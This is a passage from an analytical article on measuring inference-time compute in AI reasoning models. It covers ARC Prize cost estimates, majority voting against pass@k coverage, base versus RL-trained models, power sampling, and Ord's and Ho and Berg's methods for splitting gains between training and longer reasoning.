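| Stand-in model | When ARC Prize used its price | Price per million tokens | Cost per task |
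|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | $60 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | March 2025 | $600 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | December 2025 | $80 | $4,560 |

The cost estimate rose tenfold and then fell by 87%, although the run had finished before any of these prices was applied to it. At the released o3's price of $8, the same tokens would cost $456 per task.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, defended the change to o1-pro's price. BusinessGhana reported that he considered o1-pro a closer match because of how much test-time compute it used, but acknowledged that it was still a proxy. However, o1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1, and OpenAI said in a post quoted by Neowin (2025) that it "uses more compute than o1". If part of that price paid for extra attempts that did not appear in customers' token counts, applying it to o3-preview could count the same kind of work twice, because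 the 5.7 billion tokens already cover all 1,024 attempts. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o1-pro to settle this.

ARC Prize's current table also appears to mix two token prices. A note dated 10 December 2025 gives the new price as $80 per million tokens, and three of the four rows match it. The fourth row, for the smaller run on the public puzzles, lists 111 million tokens and a cost of $66,772, or about $602 per million. That total is ten times the December 2024 figure of $6,677, so the row evidently still uses the o1-pro price. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per task instead of the listed $167. As listed, the smaller public run looks about six times as expensive per task as the smaller semi-private run, even though it used fewer tokens per task.

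This uncertainty also affects claims about progress. In a December 2025 post that Willison quoted, ARC Prize described GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per task, as a roughly 390-fold efficiency improvement over o3-preview. That figure uses the $80 price. The improvement would be about 290-fold with o1's price and about 2,900-fold with o1-pro's.

### Which unit to use

For two runs of the same model, matching the number of attempts is good enough if the attempts have similar lengths. Matching total tokens is safer, and token counts are usually no harder to collect.

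For open-weight models of different sizes, researchers should count operations, including those used by attention and any scorer. When the chains are long, they should also check whether the ranking stays the same once memory traffic is included.

Tokens are the best available unit for separating the effect of longer reasoning from that of a better model in OpenAI's o-series. The API reports token counts, but matching by tokens assumes that the models do similar amounts of computation per token, and anyone making the comparison should state that assumption. Price can serve as a second check, since a conclusion that holds in both units is less likely to depend on a difference in model size or a temporary discount.

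A customer choosing a model should compare prices on the day of purchase, and someone with a deadline should measure elapsed time on the service they will use. In both cases the evaluator should also publish the token counts. ARC Prize published them for o3-preview, so outsiders can recalculate its costs at any price and could find the row that doesn't match.

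## Giving the model without reasoning training as many attempts

The simplest way to give GPT-4o more compute is to let it try many times. OpenAI did this in September 2024, and a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score by 4 points, to 13.4%. o1 scored 61 points higher than that with a single attempt. The extra attempts closed about 6% of the 65-point gap between the two models' single-attempt scores. On GPQA Diamond, they closed about 20% of the gap, or 5.5 of 27 points.

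If each model's final answer is chosen by a vote among its attempts, the AIME gap grows to 70 points, because voting adds more to o1's score than to GPT-4o's. On GPQA the gap falls to 22 points. Under voting, then, the number of attempts explains almost none of o1's lead in mathematics and a modest part of its lead in science. But voting is a crude way to choose an answer, and GPT-4o may have produced correct answers that were outvoted.

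### How correct answers lose a vote

Suppose a model attempts three questions 64 times each. On each question, one wrong answer is common and the other answers rarely repeat.

| | Question A | Question B | Question C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct answer in one attempt | 30% | 20% | 2% | 17% |
| Chance of the common wrong answer in one attempt | 20% | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| Chance that a vote over 64 attempts is correct | 87% | 13% | 0% | 33% |
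| Chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct | 100% | 100% | 73% | 91% |

On question B, the model gives the correct answer about 13 times and the common wrong answer about 19 times. The correct answer wins the vote only when chance reverses that order, which happens about 13% of the time. With 1,000 attempts this almost never happens, so the vote is right on question A and wrong on the other two. The vote's average accuracy then stays at 33% with more attempts. Coverage (pass@k) keeps rising because it requires only one correct attempt, and with 1,000 attempts it is practically 100% on all three questions.

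A vote over many attempts therefore measures the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. For GPT-4o on AIME 2024, that share was about two problems in 15. More votes might change a few close results but would not bring the score near 74%. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's coverage, so we can't tell from its table how many of the 64 attempts were correct.

### Coverage and the problem of selection

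Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far coverage and selection can diverge. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. The model found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts and to 98.4% with 10,000.

The researchers then tried to choose the right answer without the answer key, using a majority vote, a scoring model, or a vote weighted by the scoring model's ratings. Over the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy with any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the methods chose a wrong answer for more than half of them.

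Extra attempts are much more useful when a program can check the results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Greenblatt's GPT-4o programs for ARC-AGI puzzles can also be checked this way, since each puzzle comes with worked examples to test them on.

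Even automatic checks can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. They also examined 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions known to be correct. The 56% also includes every bug for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer dealing with a new bug may have no such tests.

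Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. To reach the same coverage, a better model therefore needed fewer attempts than a weaker one in its family by a roughly constant factor, which an evaluator could use to express its advantage. The factor doesn't show which model needs less compute, because the better model is often larger and uses more compute per attempt. With equal numbers of operations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

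### GPT-4o with other ways of choosing

*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini with GPT-4o using four methods other than voting.

In best-of-k selection, GPT-4o rated its own attempts and submitted the one it rated highest. In the step-wise version, it divided the problem into steps and chose among several candidates at each step. In self-refinement, it criticised and revised its answer. The agent workflow split each task into smaller ones and gave the model instructions written for that kind of task, as well as access to tools.

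| Method | AIME 2022–2024 | USACO (programming) | HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | Collie (writing under constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12.2 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 8 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 16.4 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o, step-wise best of 4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o, self-refinement | 9.2 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, agent workflow | 15.6 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 46.1 |
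| o1-preview | 44.0 | 44.6 | 14.6 | 34.1 |
| o1-mini | 62.0 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 53.5 |

With eight attempts to choose from, GPT-4o solved one more of the 90 AIME problems than with a single attempt. The agent workflow solved three more, which still left GPT-4o 28 points behind o1-preview. The workflow did much better on programming, where it closed over 40% of the gap to o1-preview and passed o1-mini. Some of that gain may come from tools or task-specific instructions rather than more sampling.

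Step-wise selection and self-refinement often made GPT-4o perform worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to long intermediate text, which made the model drift from the original question, and to revisions that broke the required format. Extra tokens can therefore lower the score of a chat model that wasn't trained to use them.

On HotpotQA, where the o1 models had little advantage to begin with, GPT-4o with eight attempts beat both of them. When people chose among four of GPT-4o's attempts, accuracy rose to 33%, while it stayed below 15% with every automatic selector. So GPT-4o often produced a correct answer that the selectors did not pick. However, people who can check facts also use their own knowledge to choose, which contributed to the 33%.

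Eight attempts is also a small number. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran nine models five times on eight kinds of task. They used the answer key to count a question as solved if any of the five answers was correct, which removed the problem of selecting one. Four of the tests show how much the result depends on the task. 3SAT is a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that satisfy many conditions at once, and Omni-MATH consists of olympiad problems.

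| Test | GPT-4o, average attempt | GPT-4o, any of 5 | o1, average attempt | o1, any of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 73.3 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.9 | 40.1 | 67.5 | 81.2 |
| 3SAT | 13.0 | 35.1 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 90.4 |

With perfect selection among five attempts, GPT-4o scored 60 points below a single attempt by o1 on AIME 2025, but only 2.5 points below on GPQA. Balachandran and colleagues concluded that simpler training, which only taught a conventional model to recognise its good solutions, could have produced the GPQA improvement.

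The GPQA numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. Each question has four possible answers, so five random guesses would include the correct one 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time. GPT-4o's coverage of 74.2% is no better. GPT-4o is not guessing at random, since it gets 48% with one attempt, but its coverage is little evidence of whether it ever found a sound argument for the correct answer. Coverage is more informative on AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and five random guesses would include the correct one only 0.5% of the time.

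Balachandran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts on AIME 2025 and on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. On the easy travelling salesman problems, its coverage rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1, but on the hard ones it barely changed. On AIME 2025, coverage rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

The success on easy routes may be partly due to the small number of possible routes. A round trip through six points has only 60 possible orders, so 256 attempts with a perfect checker come close to trying them all. The number of possible routes grows very quickly as points are added, and the success of sampling then depends on the model already giving good routes a higher probability.

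The researchers also tested repeated revision, with up to 32 rounds for GPT-4o. After each wrong answer, a critic that knew the solution gave feedback without revealing it. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o gained more from independent attempts than from this feedback, while o1 gained more from the feedback. This suggests that o1 is better at using a previous attempt, an ability that a comparison of independent attempts does not measure.

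### Base models that catch up

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in many ways besides reasoning training. OpenAI has not released o1's base model, so outsiders cannot test o1 before and after that training. They can run this test on open models, and the results favour reasoning training less than the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 does.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several open models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models that had reasoning training. Both versions received the same prompts and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The trained version was always better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base model caught up and then overtook it. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained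 version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another pair of models, the trained version led by almost 30 points with one attempt but eventually fell behind as attempts increased.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reasoning training makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. They found that the base model assigned a high probability to the reasoning that the trained model wrote. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that its own base model had missed. The coverage test can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

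A common objection is that guessing inflates coverage. If a model guessed AIME answers uniformly from the 1,000 possible numbers, it would solve 6% of the problems with 64 attempts, 23% with 256 and 64% with 1,024. A real model would probably guess better, since it can rule out many numbers without solving the problem. Guessing may also have inflated one of Brown and colleagues' results. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, went from 0.27% on MATH to 57% with 10,000 attempts, but never wrote a correct program for CodeContests with the same number. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little code in training, but another possible reason is that a short numerical answer is far easier to guess than a program.

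Because of this problem, critics prefer to count a question as solved only when the reasoning is also correct. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, focusing on questions that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, the base model answered seven such questions. One was ambiguous, and the model produced at least one correct chain of thought for five of the other six. The trained model answered six, four of them with correct reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced correct reasoning for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25.

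In these samples, guessing did not help the base model more than the trained one, but a difference of one AIME question is too small to be conclusive. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing is a less likely explanation because a model can hardly guess a program that passes every test. But the programming results are weaker evidence about base models, because none of the comparisons started from a plain one. One started from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

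What counts as a new solution is also unclear. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. If a base model fails 1,000 times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. Raising that chance to 50% would make a practically unsolvable problem solvable for a user, even though the base model could already have written the solution.

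Other papers report that some kinds of reasoning training do extend what a model can solve. The main example is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied unusually long training runs. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as part of an open debate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for training on problems in a planned order. If ProRL and the curriculum paper are right, the crossovers show a limit of particular training runs, and a company that trains for longer, as OpenAI may have done, could get past it.

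Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with the version that had reasoning training. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and drew 512 answers per problem from each version.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, coverage | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| After reasoning training, coverage | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

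The trained model's lead lasted until 128 attempts and disappeared at 256. Over most of this range, the base model needed two to four times as many attempts to match the trained model's coverage. For example, it needed about four attempts to match what the trained model covered in one.

Without the answer key, the trained model did better. A vote over 16 attempts gave the base model 16.7% and the trained model 25.8%, averaged over the four years. This is the comparison that matters to most users, because they need one answer they can rely on. The base model's vote over 16 attempts recovered about 70% of the gain from training, compared with 6% for GPT-4o's vote over 64, but the training had added only 9 points. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. Reasoning training alone raised its R1-Zero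 model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. o1's lead over GPT-4o is closer to that size, so the results from small models may understate the effect of OpenAI's training.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two models. The base model wrote the text, but where the two models' choices of next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's. These replacements made up only 4% of the tokens, but with one attempt per problem they recovered about 90% of the gain from training. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, 6 points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clearer than its lead over the base model, which could be due to chance.

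A few of the trained model's choices made the base model more accurate without the same loss of variety, so the trained model's narrower coverage doesn't fully measure what it learned. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never have found.

### Getting the gain by sampling alone

If reasoning training only makes good solutions more likely, a better sampling method might achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using power sampling. It favours solutions that, taken as a whole, already have a high probability under the base model, and it needs no answer key or scorer.

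Suppose a model can write four solutions to a problem. One begins with step A and has a probability of 40%. The other three begin with step B and have a probability of 20% each. Ordinary sampling starts with B 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature setting makes the model favour its most likely next token, so it starts with B even more often. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete solution to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With α = 4, the solution starting with A has a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, while the other three together have 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so power sampling chooses A 84% of the time.

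The sampler can't list every possible solution, so it uses rewriting as an approximation. After the model writes a block of text, the sampler picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The sampler then compares how likely the two versions are and decides, partly at random, which one to keep. It repeats this several times before the model writes the next block.

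Karan and Du applied the method to three small open models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it nearly matched reasoning training. On HumanEval, a programming test, it did better than a model trained on mathematics. It also kept the answers varied, so its coverage over many attempts was higher than the trained model's. For these models and tests, sampling could replace much of the training.

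The method greatly increases inference compute. Zhang and colleagues used the original settings of 16 blocks with 10 rewrites after each. A rewrite covers half of the existing text on average, so the model writes about 43 times as many tokens as it would for one ordinary solution of the same length. The method should therefore be compared with a vote over dozens of attempts, although it returns one answer and may look like a single attempt in a table. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, say the standard procedure takes a lot of compute and propose rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

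Later tests on harder problems showed weaker results. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reasoning training raised it to 84.4%. Across three models from two families, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training. Power sampling also didn't widen the range of problems solved. In eight runs, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

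Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Qwen3-4B scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 10.0% without it. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8% with power sampling and 9.6% without, but always choosing the most likely next token did almost as well, at 13.3%. The trained model scored about 23% on both sets. The share of answers that ended without a result rose from 12% to 22%, so the method seems to have trouble with long solutions.

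Adding a single token worked better and took much less compute. The trained model usually began its solutions with "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with the same word, its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The base model evidently had some ability that ordinary prompts did not bring out. But the researchers found the word by looking at a trained model, and it did not recover the other two thirds of the gain.

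### Where repeated sampling levels off

Reasoning models also gain from repeated attempts, but the gains eventually shrink. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported 32 runs of GPT-5, then a recent OpenAI reasoning model, on the 290 FrontierMath problems. Correct guesses are very unlikely because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

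GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points for the first to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI estimated that the share solved at least once would level off below 50%. It then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran each another 100 times, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

Ten problems are too few to rule out rare successes elsewhere in the set. Epoch AI also describes a case in which a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, so it would need about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of one complete solution. Errors in the test may explain some of the levelling-off, because a model could fail a faulty problem however often it tried. The 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

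Different models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch AI's runs of all available models together solved 57%, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run did. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 that nothing else did, so access to a new tool added more solved problems than many further attempts by GPT-5. In comparisons between model generations, a straight line fitted to the older model's results from a few attempts can therefore greatly overstate how many problems it would solve with thousands.

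### Equal attempts are not equal tokens

All these comparisons count attempts, but a reasoning model's attempts are usually much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) takes length into account in a comparison on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

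Sixteen attempts by GPT-4o would therefore take about 11,400 tokens, roughly 30% more than one attempt by R1. DeepSeek did not give the exact score, but reported that a vote over 16 attempts barely improved GPT-4o's result, so the extra tokens did not close the gap with R1. According to DeepSeek, this is because independent attempts cannot build on one another, whereas R1 can return to an earlier step and correct a mistake.

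However, GPT-4o and R1 come from different companies, and R1 may have started from a base model that was better at mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 79.8% for R1. The gap between the two chat models is therefore about 30 of the 70 points between GPT-4o and R1. A vote among DeepSeek-V3's answers would test what R1's reasoning training added more fairly than a vote among GPT-4o's.

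If GPT-4o's solutions in OpenAI's AIME test were also about 711 tokens long, its 64 attempts used about 45,000 tokens per problem. OpenAI has not said how many tokens o1 used per problem at its maximal setting. If o1 used fewer than 45,000, GPT-4o scored 61 points lower despite using more tokens. If o1 used more, part of its lead may come from the extra tokens.

Comparing the models at equal token budgets instead of equal numbers of attempts can also favour the base model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained Qwen3-4B wrote 6,504 tokens per answer and the base model wrote 3,248, so the base model could make two attempts for every one by the trained model. The base model's coverage was slightly higher with 128 attempts against 64 (52.5% against 51.9%), and it led by 4.5 points with 256 against 128. The crossover therefore comes at about half as many attempts when the token budgets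 are equal.

When the final answer was chosen by a vote among attempts instead of with the answer key, the trained model scored higher with fewer tokens. The base model scored 16.7% with 16 votes, using about 52,000 tokens per problem, while the trained model scored 19.3% with a single answer and an eighth as many tokens.

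## Comparing scores at equal reasoning length

A vote among short attempts is a limited test of what a chat model could do with more tokens, because independent attempts cannot build on one another. Evaluators can also estimate how well the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more than the chat model. If it would still score higher, longer reasoning cannot explain that remaining lead.

### How to split a gain by length

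The method needs a reasoning model with adjustable length and the chat model it came from.

1. Run the reasoning model on a test at several lengths, and each time record its score and the average number of tokens it writes.
2. Plot the scores against the token counts on a logarithmic axis, and fit a line through them.
3. Run the chat model on the same test, and record its score and token count.
4. Read the line at the chat model's token count. This estimates what the reasoning model would score at that length.
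5. Subtract the chat model's score from the estimate to get the gain at equal length. Subtract the estimate from the reasoning model's highest score to get the gain from longer reasoning.

Suppose a chat model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens per question, while a reasoning model scores 50% with 10,000 and 70% with 100,000. The reasoning model gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so extending that trend down to 1,000 tokens gives it a score of 30%. That is 10 points above the chat model at the same length. The other 40 points of the 50-point gain come from longer reasoning.

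The plot has to use the number of reasoning tokens a model wrote rather than its token limit, because raising a limit that a model never approaches doesn't make it reason for longer. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models at medium effort used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed.

### Why outsiders used Claude instead of o1

OpenAI has not said which base model o1 started from, so nobody outside the company can be sure that GPT-4o is the right comparison. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was easier to study because users could switch its extended thinking off or give it a budget, such as 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, without changing the model.

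Claude 3.7 Sonnet's likely starting point was also public. Anthropic described the model with thinking off as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI therefore treated the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet as the model before reasoning training, and Ord later did the same. Ho and Berg had too few results to analyse the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families. DeepSeek's models have a further problem, since the chat model DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on outputs from an early version of R1.

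Even a chat model's short answer may contain a chain of thought. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) gave logic questions to models from different years. Those from December 2023 usually replied with just "True" or "False", while those from 2024 wrote roughly 100 times as many tokens for the same prompt. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step helped little, probably because it already did so. A comparison with GPT-4o therefore measures how much long reasoning improves on short reasoning, rather than on an answer with no reasoning.

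### Ord's split of the Claude gains

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) applied the method to Epoch AI's results on three tests. MATH level 5 consists of the hardest problems in MATH, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME. The gains are in percentage points.

| Test | Total gain | At equal length | From longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
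|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's answers. A gain of 28 points over a 30-fold increase is 19 points for each tenfold increase. On the mock AIME, the gain was about 30 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a 30-fold increase gives 44 points, close to the 45 in the table.

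We can also use these slopes to convert the equal-length gains into token savings. On MATH level 5, the gain of 6 points equals the effect of doubling the length, so 3.7 Sonnet should have matched 3.5 Sonnet's score with about half as many tokens. On the mock AIME, the gain of 4 points equals the effect of making the reasoning 1.4 times as long, so it should have needed about three quarters as many. Training therefore made the model somewhat more efficient, but most of the increase in its score required much more text.

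Ord separated the two sources of improvement because their costs differ. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he guesses that reasoning training added only about 1% to the cost of training these early models. Using 30 times as many tokens, however, makes every answer cost about 30 times as much, though Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes how much that increase matters.

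### Ho and Berg's compute-equivalent gain

Two months earlier, Ho and Berg had used the same results to estimate how many times more training compute a chat model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. They called this factor the compute-equivalent gain.

To estimate the compute-equivalent gain, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for a family of chat models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the training compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the chat model's actual training compute. If a chat model trained with 10 units of compute would have needed 90 to match the reasoning model, the gain is 9.

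For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the estimated gain was a factor of about 9. Across the OpenAI and Claude models and the three tests, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4o was the most speculative, because o3 may have started from the newer GPT-4.1. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of any of these models, so a factor of 10 was a very large gain for the compute added. But that factor includes the effect of longer answers, and the training figure excludes the compute used to generate them.

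Ho and Berg used Claude models to separate the two effects. They measured the effect of training by the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and the effect of longer reasoning by the further gain from turning thinking on. They found that the two contributed roughly equally. Because the two gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each. Ord instead attributed between 63% and 92% of the gain to longer reasoning.

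### Why the same data gave different answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. Ho and Berg noted this as a source of uncertainty but still attributed all of the improvement with thinking off to training. Ord attributed the part due to extra length to inference compute instead.

By Ord's slopes, training's share of the gain depends heavily on whether the points from longer reasoning count as training. On the mock AIME, two to three times as many tokens would add 9 to 14 points. If those points count as training, training's part of the gain rises from 4 points to between 13 and 18, or from 8% of the total to between 27% and 37%. On MATH level 5, training's share rises from 18% to between 34% and 44%. For GPQA Diamond, Ord says only that the length increased more than tenfold. If the increase was between 10- and 30-fold, training's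 share rises from 37% to between 50% and 67%.

With the thinking-off comparison, Ord's numbers are also fairly close to an even split. The remaining difference may come from the units. Ord measured the gains in percentage points, while Ho and Berg measured them in factors of training compute. The two are related by an S-shaped curve, so near the top a few more points can correspond to a large increase in compute.

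Ord's version is a more direct comparison at equal length, because a model can still write a long answer with thinking off. Ho and Berg's version is closer to what a user sees when switching thinking off in the newer model.

### How far to trust the line

Because 3.7 Sonnet's outputs were always longer than 3.5 Sonnet's, Ord extended the line to lengths two to three times shorter than the shortest one measured. The equal-length gain is therefore an extrapolation that depends most on the line's shape in a range with no data.

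A straight line is also wrong near 0% and 100%. For example, suppose scores follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises from 20% to 80% as tokens increase a hundredfold. At one thirtieth of the tokens needed to score 50%, the curve gives 11%, but a straight line through the 20% and 80% points gives 6%. This 5-point difference is larger than Ord's whole equal-length gain on the mock AIME. Ord acknowledged the problem and tried S-shaped curves, and the equal-length gain was still substantially smaller than the gain from longer reasoning. The conclusion that longer reasoning contributed more is therefore safer than the figure of 92%.

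On some tests, scores may not follow a line. On *ReasonLab*'s multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose sharply when models began to reason and then hardly changed as they reasoned for longer. A line fitted to the flat part would predict scores that are too high at short lengths, and so overstate the gain at equal length.

Ho and Berg also had few measurements. They compared 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet at three thinking budgets and with thinking off, so each line is based on about four data points from one model. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a mid-range score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The 9-point equal-length gain on that test could easily be several points higher or lower.

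The assumed base model could bias the result in either direction. If Anthropic improved 3.7 Sonnet in other ways, those improvements would show up in the equal-length gain, and reasoning training would have contributed even less than Ord estimated. If 3.5 Sonnet had already received some reasoning training, the equal-length gain would be too small. The 30-fold increase in length may also have been unusually large. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Anthropic made the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason much more concisely.

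### A range for o1

The percentages from Claude do not apply directly to o1, but the same method gives a range. Ord read OpenAI's o1 chart as showing AIME scores rising from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. How much of the 65-point gap between single attempts by GPT-4o and o1 this slope explains depends on o1's unpublished token count.

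| o1's tokens per problem, compared with GPT-4o's | Points from longer reasoning | Points at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 30 | 35 |
| 30 times as many | 44 | 21 |
| 100 times as many | 60 | 5 |

A logistic curve through the same 20% and 80% marks leaves a lead of 33, 18 and 6 points at equal length, so the shape of the curve affects the estimate less than the missing token count does. In DeepSeek's test, R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. If o1 at its maximal setting wrote somewhat more than R1, longer reasoning would account for roughly half to two thirds of its lead on AIME. That estimate also assumes that OpenAI's chart shows the same model and setting as o1's published single-attempt score.

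### Making a model stop or continue

Experimenters can directly set how long an open model reasons. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues developed a method for this called budget forcing in *s1* (2025). To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work.

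The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, to imitate 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, stopping on its own | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The trained model solved two more of the 30 AIME problems when it was forced to continue reasoning. The gain levelled off after the software had added "Wait" six times, and blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The earlier rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, between the untrained and trained models, reflects both training and longer answers. But extra tokens alone would probably not have produced it, since the untrained model could not match the trained one even with a vote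 over 64 attempts.

Muennighoff and colleagues also showed that an evaluator who just sorts answers by length, without controlling how long the model reasons, might wrongly conclude that longer reasoning does harm. When they resampled until every answer fit under a length limit, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suggest that short answers tend to come from the model being on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and attempts to fix them.

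Cutting a model off also biases the comparison, because a model interrupted halfway through a long solution has wasted most of its tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an open 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions. In one condition, the model reasoned as usual until budget forcing stopped it. In the other, the researchers filled the thinking section with a sentence saying the model had finished thinking, so it went straight to writing a solution.

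On problems from the 2023 AMC, another American school competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it when each condition had about 700 tokens. Since the model and the number of tokens were the same, the 22-point difference came from how the model used the tokens. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking was better when the model had one attempt, but skipping it was better when the model had two or more attempts and only one had to be correct.

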